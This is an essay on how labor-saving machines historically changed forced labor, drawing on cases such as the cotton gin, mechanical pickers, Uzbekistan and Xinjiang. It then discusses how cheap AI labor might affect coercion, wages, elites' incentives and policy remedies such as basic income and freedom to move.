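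The two clearest declines in coercion came in cotton picking, in the American South and Uzbekistan. In both places, the old system was already weakening before the machines arrived. Five conditions explain much of the difference between the cases, although each has exceptions or rests on little evidence.

### Which task the machine takes over

Coercion should fall when a machine does the work that employers force people to do, and grow when it removes a bottleneck at another stage of production. The cotton gin and Cuba's steam mills removed such bottlenecks, while the mechanical cotton picker did the field work.

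A machine can take over a coerced worker's task without freeing the worker. AI Impacts quotes Angela Lakwete's finding that planters who bought Joseph Eve's self-feeding gin moved their skilled ginners to growing cotton and left the machine to "only the most ordinary" workers. A machine reduces coercion only if it takes over most of what coerced workers do or leaves their owner with no other profitable use for them.

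Prussia is a different kind of exception. Industry there made labor more valuable, yet lords with industrial capital ended labor dues sooner. Ashraf and colleagues argue that they did so because industrial work needed care that force could not easily produce. So a bottleneck should lead to more coercion only if the work beside it is simple enough to supervise.

Some improvements let workers produce more without taking over any of their tasks. Sheridan, writing about Caribbean sugar, repeats a distinction between mechanical technology, which replaces human or animal power, and biological technology. The Mexican cotton seed that spread through the South was biological. People still picked every boll, but they picked far more in a day. Language models have so far had a similar effect in scam compounds, where a captive with translation software can run many more conversations. An employer could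 respond by holding fewer people or by expanding the business, so the effect on coercion depends largely on how much more the employer can sell.

### How far output expands

Suppose an employer has 100 workers, and a machine halves the labor needed for each unit of output. He then needs 50 workers if output stays the same, 100 if it doubles, and 150 if it triples. Employers should therefore want fewer coerced workers when output falls short of doubling and more when it more than doubles.

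Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, works out when a lower price will increase sales by enough. In his model, competition forces producers to pass their savings on to buyers, so halving the labor per unit also halves the price. The number of workers is

L = D(p)/A,

where D(p) is the quantity that buyers want at price p, and A is output per worker. A 1 percent rise in A then changes employment by about ε − 1 percent. Here ε is the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If ε stays at 0.5, halving the price raises sales by 41 percent, and the employer in the example needs 71 workers. If it stays at 1.5, sales rise by 183 percent and he needs 141.

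The same industry can need more labor at first and less later. In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed roughly three times as much labor. But it employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011, when its figures also included synthetic cloth. Imports caused part of the decline, but Bessen also argues that people who can barely afford clothes buy much more when cloth gets cheaper, and stop doing so once they have plenty. He was not studying coercion, but his argument suggests that a machine is more likely to increase it early in a product's history, when many people still cannot afford the product.

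Cotton growing before the Civil War passed the threshold easily. Olmstead and Rhode calculate that output grew 2.4 percentage points a year faster than the enslaved farm workforce in the cotton counties. At that rate, the labor needed to produce a pound of cotton falls to about a quarter of its original level over 60 years. Output had to quadruple to keep the same number of people at work, and it grew about fiftyfold.

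The gin and better seed can't have caused all of that growth by making cotton cheaper, because the real price of cotton fell by only about a quarter. Most of the extra demand must have come from other sources, above all the growth of the British mills. To predict how a machine will affect coercion, we therefore need to know how fast the market is growing for other reasons.

The price figures also suggest that cotton buyers received about a fifth of the gain in output per worker and slaveholders received the rest. Each year, the price of cotton fell 0.5 percent and the price of a young enslaved man rose 1.9 percent, which together equal the 2.4 percent gain in output per worker. This estimate is rough, and the match is partly luck, since the price of a slave also depended on interest rates and on what buyers expected cotton to earn. But it shows how a growing market can make each coerced worker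 more valuable.

A machine that saves nearly all the labor is different, because output would have to grow enormously to keep everyone at work. By Pomfret's figures, a Soviet cotton-picking machine cut harvest labor by at least 95 percent, so output would have had to grow at least twentyfold. That labor saving is why Uzbekistan could bring in a record harvest in 2026 with far fewer hand pickers.

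When expanding output raises demand for labor, coercion increases only where employers are able to coerce. British handloom weavers, for example, gained from the spinning boom because they were free to take the best offer.

### Whether coerced labor delays the machine

If force keeps labor cheap, employers who can use it should adopt labor-saving machines later than similar employers who cannot. The best evidence comes from the Mississippi flood of 1927, after which planters who had lost workers bought more machines. Hornbeck and Naidu cite a 1931 bulletin from Mississippi's farm advisory service. It called the departure of Black workers a "serious problem" and compared five plantations that used tenants with five that used tractors, to see whether machines might be the solution.

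However, employers also mechanize when free workers become scarce. *Fighting for Growth*, a study of industrializing England, found that labor-saving machines spread further where the armed forces recruited heavily. It used how easily warships could reach different parts of the coast to separate the effect of recruitment from other local differences. Recruitment was only weakly associated with the adoption of machines that did not save labor. So the flood may have led planters to mechanize because it took away cheap workers, whether or not force had kept them cheap.

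In the lecture slides *Political Economy of Labor Control and Coercion*, Acemoglu (2011) describes a sequence in which scarce labor encourages labor-saving technology, which may then make coercion less important to the elite. He adds that this depends on the technology. If machines and workers are strong complements, plentiful rather than scarce labor encourages new machines.

This helps explain why slaveholders in Cuba and Mississippi readily bought steam mills and gins, which made field workers more valuable. Coerced labor is more likely to delay a machine that would replace workers, such as a tractor or a mechanical cotton picker.

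Even this narrower claim has exceptions. Heinicke and Grove found that the South's old labor system did little to slow the spread of the mechanical picker once it was on sale, though many workers had left by then. Historians also dispute the weight Whatley gives to annual contracts in delaying earlier machines, and some blame small farms, the climate and the difficulty of the crop.

### Exits and the laws that close them

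Workers who can leave for something better should face less coercion, unless employers or governments can close off the alternatives. In Bohemia the law closed off almost all of them. Klein and Ogilvie report that a serf needed the lord's permission even to work elsewhere temporarily, and often had to pay a fee or find a replacement. Lords had to return one another's runaways. Villagers reported neighbors who left illegally, because those who stayed had to do the missing people's share of the work.

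The value of running away depends on who else is hiring. In the model of Acemoglu and Wolitzky, a worker's outside option is

u = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]·G,

where ũ is what a free employer would pay, G is the general level of coercion, and γ is the chance that a runaway lands with another coercive employer. If that happens to one runaway in five, each unit of coercion in the economy lowers everyone's outside option by a quarter of a unit. If it happens to four in five, the loss is 4 units. A few safe destinations can therefore improve conditions even for people who never run away.

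The early Spanish colonies on the Río de la Plata are an older example. Acemoglu describes how colonists near Buenos Aires failed to enslave the local hunter-gatherers and soon left, starving. Farther inland, the colonists found the Guaraní, who lived in settled communities, and forced them to produce food by taking over their hierarchy. Hunter-gatherers could move away more easily than farmers, but the Guaraní also had rulers whose authority the Spaniards could use.

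Employers can keep workers from better jobs without locking them in, by weakening rival employers. In a model by Acemoglu, an elite that controls the state taxes middle-class businesses even when it gets none of the revenue, because those businesses then compete less for labor and wages fall. Conning and Kevane write that a ban on contracts that tie land to labor may help workers, but warn that landlords may respond with cruder ways of limiting workers' choices, such as refusing to rent out land.

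This is one reason abolition has often changed less than promised. Stanziani notes in *Bondage* that new forms of forced labor appeared after the official end of slavery. Emperor Joseph II formally abolished serfdom in Bohemia in 1781, but peasants there owed labor until 1848. Abolition did not increase wage employment in Egypt's cotton districts, according to the African Economic History Network's *Trade, Slavery, and State Coercion in 19th Century Egypt*.

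The main evidence against this condition comes from industrial Britain, where employers prosecuted more workers for leaving when other jobs paid better. Mississippi planters also turned to guards when the flood made it easier for their workers to go north. Better alternatives can increase coercion at first, because more people try to leave. Whether coercion then declines depends on whether employers can stop them, which depends on the courts, the police and, as in Britain, the vote.

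### Coercion for political ends

A government that forces people to work partly to control them may continue after machines have made their labor unnecessary. In Xinjiang, the main case, officials kept transferring rural workers while machines took over most of the cotton harvest. In Uzbekistan, where the government mainly wanted cheap cotton, conscription mostly ended once it became a commercial liability.

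This is the least certain of the five conditions. The evidence comes heavily from one region where researchers cannot interview workers freely, and the transfers may also have economic aims, since factories can use the labor. A stricter test would be whether officials continued the transfers when employers had no use for the workers. If officials stopped, the evidence for a political motive would be weaker.

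When machines make workers unnecessary, a hostile government or employer that wants political control can drive them away instead of forcing them to work. Black voters in the American South were evicted in this way in the 1960s.

### Limits of the evidence

Ten cases are too few to test five conditions together. Even if each condition were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, and most would have no case. The cases are also not independent. Six concern cotton, and British spinning machines created much of the demand that made the American cotton gin so profitable.

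Historians have also paid most attention to machines that seemed to change history. A machine that slightly reduced coercion on a few estates would have left fewer records and attracted fewer researchers. Because the gin is famous, people are more inclined to credit it with everything that followed. PBS's *Growth and Entrenchment of Slavery* places the 70 percent rise in the enslaved population between 1790 and 1810 right after its account of the gin. But the first federal census was in 1790, so the census can't show whether growth was slower before the invention.

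Measured growth also depends on the starting year. In Macmillan's *Growth of Cotton Production in the United States, 1790–1830*, output rises 233-fold between 1790 and 1830 but only tenfold between 1800 and 1830. AI Impacts compared the figures with older export records and found that 1790 was an unusually poor year, so starting there exaggerates the later growth.

The most careful studies are mostly about changes other than new machines. Saleh studied a rise in the price of cotton, Hornbeck and Naidu a loss of workers, and Dippel and colleagues the decline of Caribbean sugar planters. Each of these changes came largely from outside the local labor market, which makes cause and effect easier to separate. To apply the results to a machine, we have to assume it would change the value of labor or workers' alternatives in the same way. A machine can change both at once, and no study here measures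 the combined effect on coercion.

Comparisons between countries have a different weakness. Klein and Ogilvie point out that the records needed to separate the effect of scarce labor from that of law and politics do not survive. They avoided this problem by comparing villages under the same laws, but such a comparison can't show what happens when the laws change, and in most of these cases a change in the law formally ended coercion.

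War or reform usually brought that change, often while technology was changing too, as in Prussia and Cuba. In the United States, the Civil War ended slavery more than 80 years before a practical mechanical cotton picker went on sale, so nobody can know whether slavery would have survived that machine.

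## What cheap AI labor would do to the reasons for coercion

Each machine in the ten cases took over one task or a few. An owner whose workers no longer had to clean cotton could send them into the fields. AI combined with capable robots could in principle do the fieldwork too, and any other work the owner wanted done, so the owner would have no other job to move a captive to. Aristotle's remark about shuttles that weave by themselves therefore fits AI better than it fitted the steam engine.

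The hopeful argument about AI has three premises: machines will do any job for less than it costs to hold a person, holding people always costs money, and employers coerce people only to get work out of them. If all three were true, nobody would pay to coerce anyone. Coercion certainly costs money, although monitoring software may be making it cheaper. Machines are less certain to undercut captives everywhere soon, and some people who use force want something other than work.

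### Slow robots, cheap captives and other motives

Much of the work that private employers force people to do is physical, and software alone can't do it. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) note that manual work may take longer to automate than mental work. A shortage of machines for AI to operate could then benefit manual workers for a while, at the expense of office workers. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) also expect robotics to arrive later than AI that can do desk work.

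That delay would help manual workers who are free to take the best offer, but it could make coerced workers more valuable to their captors. If software designs buildings and schedules deliveries for almost nothing, more construction goes ahead, and people are still needed to carry bricks. Automating the design and scheduling would then raise demand for manual work, as the cotton gin raised demand for cotton picking.

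Coerced labor can cost so little that it would delay the adoption of even a capable robot. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does an office employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80 percent less than the employee costs. A firm paying someone $50,000 would buy it. But a kiln owner who could feed and guard a bonded laborer for $1,500 a year would not pay $10,000 a year for a machine, even one that molded bricks just as well. If the machine's price halved every two years, it would take about five and a half years to drop below $1,500. The wait could be longer where power is unreliable or nobody can do repairs, problems that also helped keep Soviet cotton machines idle.

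Some coercion would continue even if AI labor were free. Commercial sexual exploitation and state-imposed labor together made up more than a third of forced labor in the 2021 global estimate. Sex traffickers want money, but their customers are paying for a person. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) expects people to be able to design their own AI partners, on a screen or as robots. These might draw away some customers, but nobody knows how many.

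States coerce labor for more than one reason. A government that conscripts people to harvest a crop would probably stop once machines could do it more cheaply, and an army with autonomous weapons might need fewer conscripts. But a government that uses work to watch and discipline a minority, as China's appears to do in Xinjiang, could keep people in their jobs even when the work is no longer needed.

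### What happens to wages when computers can do every job

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what would happen to wages if AI could do all valuable work and computing power kept growing. In his model, people or computers can do any kind of work:

X = L + Q/α.

X is the amount of work done, L is human labor, Q is the computing power assigned to the job, and α is the computing power needed to match one person. To cover physical work, Restrepo lets Q include the energy machines use.

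He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing food and energy. Computers eventually take part in all the bottleneck work. They may leave people some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or live performance. Wages settle at or below

wage = A × α,

where A is what one more unit of computing power would produce elsewhere, and α is for the most computing-intensive job the person can do. Suppose it takes 50 units of computing power to match an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit could otherwise produce 20 cents of output. The bookkeeper earns $10 an hour. No employer would pay more, because a computer could do the work for $10. If the wage fell below that, employers would hire bookkeepers and use the computing power for something else.

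The wage stays at $10 no matter how rich the economy becomes. If all human labor is equivalent to 500 units of computing power and computers supply another 500, workers earn half of all income. If computers supply 49,500 units instead, workers earn 1 percent. Restrepo concludes that labor's share of income falls toward zero.

But Restrepo also finds that in a competitive economy, workers as a group should earn at least as much as they did before AI, because any group of them could in principle set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He notes that this reasoning breaks down if people need something else that is scarce, such as land, because they would have to outbid the AI economy for it. It also assumes that people can leave. Sugar planters in Barbados owned nearly all the land, so freed slaves there had little chance of setting up on their own.

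Restrepo doesn't discuss coercion, but his wage formula implies a limit on what a captive is worth. An employer gains nothing by forcing someone to do a job that a computer would do for less than it costs to feed and guard them. But free workers also have to buy food with their wages. The table assumes that food and shelter cost $3 a day, coercion costs $2 a day, and free workers earn what the machine would cost.

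| Cost of a machine to do a day's work | Employer's daily gain from a captive | Gain if monitoring cuts coercion to $0.50 | What a free worker has left after food and shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | $7.00 | $8.50 | $9 |
| $4 | −$1.00 | $0.50 | $1 |
| $2 | −$3.00 | −$1.50 | −$1 |

If the machine costs $12, coercion still pays well. If it costs $2, coercion doesn't pay, but free workers can't live on their wages. Coercion is unprofitable and free workers can support themselves only when the machine costs between $3 and $5. The width of that range equals the cost of coercion, so cheaper monitoring narrows it to between $3 and $3.50. AI could also make food and shelter cheaper, which would help free workers but would reduce the cost of keeping captives too.

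The wages Restrepo predicts could be well above subsistence. That would be good for free workers, but it would also mean that captors could still profit from forcing people to work.

### Why a captive's work and a free job can lose value together

The table treats the cost of coercion as fixed, but that cost is lower when workers have nowhere else to go. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, if the value of the work and the worker's outside option fall by the same amount, an employer has as much reason to use force as before. AI could lower both at once, and any job an escaped captive found would then pay less than it does now.

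Akshit, whose recruiter sold him to a Cambodian scam compound, had worked in banks and call centers. Language models can do some of that work, and they can also do the scammers' typing. If they made his labor less valuable to the compound but also eliminated the jobs he could have gone home to, he might have been no safer.

The value of coerced work and the value of the worker's outside option can't keep falling together forever, because an employer gains nothing from worthless work, however desperate the worker is. The outside option includes land, savings, help from relatives and public support as well as wages. An income that doesn't depend on the price of computing would keep the outside option up while the value of coerced work fell, so employers would have less reason to use force.

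### Rulers who don't need workers

Workers have gained political power as well as wages from being needed. Restrepo points out that the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, whereas in his AI economy their absence would barely matter, so a strike would achieve very little.

Carvalho argues that European elites accepted democracy and the welfare state partly because they feared strikes and riots, and paid for schools and public health partly because they needed capable workers. If machines did the work, elites would no longer need those workers. If AI surveillance and robots could put down unrest, elites would no longer need to fear it either. Carvalho concludes that they would then have little reason to pay for a basic income and might take back existing rights.

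Carvalho imagines a rich family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots. The robots grow the family's food and run its household, so the family no longer has to sell cars, hire anyone or pay tax on wages and sales. A feudal lord, by contrast, could not feed himself without peasants and had customary obligations to them. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be catastrophic.

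Drago and Laine make a similar argument by comparison with oil states. They say that powerful organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in money, usually through taxes, and they can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A government funded by oil doesn't need its people's taxes, so it has less incentive to look after them. Drago and Laine define the "intelligence curse" as the same loss of incentive in governments and companies that get their income from AI.

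But oil states vary widely. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were poor autocracies in the 1970s, and both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also compares AI to oil but states that most people in Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

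Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference largely to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a government with advanced surveillance and cheap armed drones would have less to fear from revolt. They may be right, but their prediction then depends on new methods of repression as much as on the loss of tax revenue.

The history of coerced labor also shows that being needed does not always protect people. Muscovy's landholders needed peasants, and the state bound them to the land. Mississippi planters needed pickers and put guards on the refugee camps. Being needed helped workers who could withhold their labor, but it gave employers a reason to use force against those who could not. If AI ends the need for workers, rulers would lose a reason to grant people rights and also a reason to coerce them.

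### Exclusion and neglect

Carvalho, like Drago and Laine, mainly fears that elites will abandon people, not that they will force them to work. People whose labor nobody needs, and whom the state no longer feeds or teaches, may be worse off than many bonded laborers. But nobody is forcing them to work, so a law against forced labor would not help them.

Neglect can still lead to coercion. Someone with no income has more reason to borrow from a labor broker or believe an advertisement for a job abroad. A government that doesn't depend on its people may not bother to police the brokers. If officials distribute the only income people have, they can attach conditions to it. Some Uzbeks, for example, picked cotton because they believed they would lose welfare payments if they refused.

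In the Gulf oil states, citizens can receive generous treatment while others are coerced. For example, some migrant delivery workers in the United Arab Emirates showed signs of forced labor. Robots might eventually replace these migrants, but until then, a country that grew rich from AI and shared its wealth only with citizens could treat foreign workers the same way.

### Votes, transfers and ownership

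Against the pessimists, *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, so the remedy for disempowerment is political. Norway is an encouraging example, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. Drago and Laine cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with strong democracies avoided the damage. The lesson for AI would be to strengthen democratic institutions before the money arrives. But the Norwegian state also needed its voters as workers and soldiers, so Norway can't show whether the vote alone is enough.

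Governments would also have to find money to support people who lost their jobs. Dorrell reports in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 percent of US government revenue in 2024 and 46 percent in Britain. Mass unemployment would shrink that revenue just as more people needed help.

In the framework of Growiec and colleagues, software needs physical machines to act on the world, so once AI can do all the thinking, computers and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive most of the income. They conclude that only policies that spread this income more widely can reduce inequality for long. The policies they survey include a universal basic income funded by taxes on capital, and universal basic capital, which gives everyone a stake in the machines. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like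 land.

Ownership today is very unequal. Growiec and colleagues give US Gini coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded stock, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Taxing capital also has a cost. Dorrell cites a study of British households by International Monetary Fund economists, in which a 15 percent tax on capital income left many households better off but reduced total income by more than twice the revenue it raised.

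An income helps prevent coercion mainly by letting people refuse a job. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most said they would leave their jobs if guaranteed their current salary, although a fifth would stay even if guaranteed 120 percent of it. Jacobs concludes that a basic income may be necessary but could not make up for the purpose and company that people find in work. This seriously limits the value of a basic income but does not make it less useful against coercion, because captors control workers through hunger, debt and force, not job satisfaction.

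A basic income would have to reach the people most at risk, many of whom are migrants or live in poor countries. If foreigners own 90 percent of the computers and robots that a country relies on, and its government can tax only domestic owners, a 30 percent tax raises just 3 percent of the income from those machines. Carvalho adds that AI companies could shift their profits to tax havens. Owning shares would be more secure than receiving a monthly payment, because a local official can stop a payment more easily than he can confiscate shares, but a government willing to break the law could take either.

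### The forecast for Southeast Asia

Long before machines can do everything, they may put enough people out of work to help traffickers. In 2018 the risk consultancy Verisk Maplecroft predicted this for Cambodia, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Its *Slavery and labour abuses in SE Asia to spiral due to automation* argued that displaced workers without new skills or social security would have to compete for a shrinking number of bad jobs. VOA reported that at least 137 million people risked losing their jobs.

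The job figures came from an ILO study. UN News' *As robotics advance in South-East Asia, investment needed to build skilled workforce* (2016) reports that the study found 56 percent of salaried jobs at high risk of displacement over the next couple of decades, and adds that mass displacement was "not imminent." Verisk Maplecroft reported this as an ILO estimate that 56 percent of workers "will lose their jobs." A job at high risk is one that machines could take over, but employers may not buy the machines, especially where wages are low.

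Verisk Maplecroft judged the danger of slavery by combining the ILO's figures with its own ratings of labor abuses in 21 sectors. This shows where vulnerable jobs and bad conditions overlap, but not how many displaced workers would end up in forced labor, and the consultancy gave no number.

Cambodia's clothing industry has grown since then. Verisk Maplecroft expected more than 600,000 Cambodian women to lose jobs in garments, textiles and footwear, and its percentages imply a total workforce of about 930,000. In June 2026 the labor minister said that about 1.2 million people worked in garments, footwear and travel goods, according to Kampuchea Thmey's *Cambodia's Garment Exports Hit Record High Despite Global Trade Headwinds* (2026). Exports had risen 16.4 percent in 2025 to nearly $16 billion. GIZ's *Cambodia Textile Summit 2026* (2026) also puts the workforce at over a million, mostly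 women. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the later count includes travel goods, but they show no sign of a collapse. The women do not necessarily have better alternatives than before. In a report carried in Open Development Cambodia's *Garments and textiles*, workers said the export boom had not improved their lives.

Forced labor did spread in Cambodia during these years, but in scam compounds, whose operators wanted people like Akshit for their English and office skills. Sewing robots had not put these people out of work.

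The forecast period has about a decade left, and one country's experience can't settle a forecast about five. The reasoning also remains plausible, since sudden job losses can push people into debt. Restrepo's model suggests this danger would be greatest if computing power is plentiful and each advance in software immediately makes a new task cheap to automate, because wages in some occupations could then fall overnight. If computing power is scarce, automation proceeds gradually and workers have time to change jobs. Temporary income support would be most useful against sudden wage losses, because it would reach people before they had to borrow from a recruiter.

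### Three scenarios

AI's effect on coercion depends on how much work it takes over. The table compares three possibilities, and its last column gives the policy that would probably do the most to prevent coerced labor in each.

| Scenario | Value of coerced work | Free workers' alternatives | Most important policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does some tasks of many kinds | Falls in those tasks, rises in related ones | Worse for displaced workers, better for some others | Enforcement |
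| AI does all desk work | Probably rises in physical work | Depends on how many office workers switch | Freedom to move |
| AI and robots do everything | Falls to the cost of the machine | Depends mostly on transfers and ownership | Control of AI |

Partial automation is the scenario closest to the present and to the historical cases, in which machines made some coerced workers less useful and others more so. Since nobody can predict every new labor bottleneck, governments would do best to enforce existing laws wherever demand for low-paid manual work is growing quickly. They have reasons to do so because they still depend on workers for taxes and votes. Displaced workers would also need income support, but that alone would not free workers who are physically confined.

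If AI did all desk work, the effect on manual workers would depend on how many desk workers joined them and how much demand for manual work grew. Suppose 60 of every 100 workers have desk jobs and all of them switch to physical work. The supply of manual workers would rise from 40 to 100, so demand would have to reach two and a half times its current level to keep wages steady. In rich countries, where many people work in offices, wages could fall and income support might matter most. Poor countries have fewer office workers to displace, and their people could benefit from a worldwide shortage of manual workers. Employers would then have more reason to stop them from leaving, using debts, confiscated passports and visas that bind them to one firm.

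Who gained from cheap AI labor would depend on who was free to move, as it did when the spinning boom enriched British weavers but not enslaved cotton pickers. Letting migrants change employers without losing their visas would help those most at risk more than a payment they might not qualify for.

Once machines can do everything more cheaply than a captive, employers have no economic reason to force people to do ordinary work. Sexual exploitation and political coercion could continue. Most people would depend on income from something other than a job, and whoever controlled the AI systems would largely decide whether they received that income and whether the police protected them.

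Control of AI would also affect how easily a government could coerce people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that even dictators now rely on other people to carry out the work of the state, and that obedient AI could end this dependence. The Uzbek government conscripted cotton pickers through governors, head teachers and hospital directors, any of whom might have refused or complained. Software would carry out such orders without complaint unless someone had designed it to reject them.

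Carvalho proposes limiting how much of the economy a few AI companies can control, choosing some legislators by lot, and having more democracies build their own AI systems. Drago and Laine want AI that individual users control, so that ordinary people keep some economic power. Competition between AI companies would make it harder for any one company to cut off people's access to AI, but Carvalho concedes that elites could stop needing workers even if AI were cheap and available to everyone.

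Workers will find it easier to win such protections while employers still need their labor. Dorrell describes how American dockworkers went on strike and secured limits on fully automated equipment, and how Hollywood writers won restrictions on AI after striking for nearly five months. Both groups could stop work that their employers could not yet do without them.
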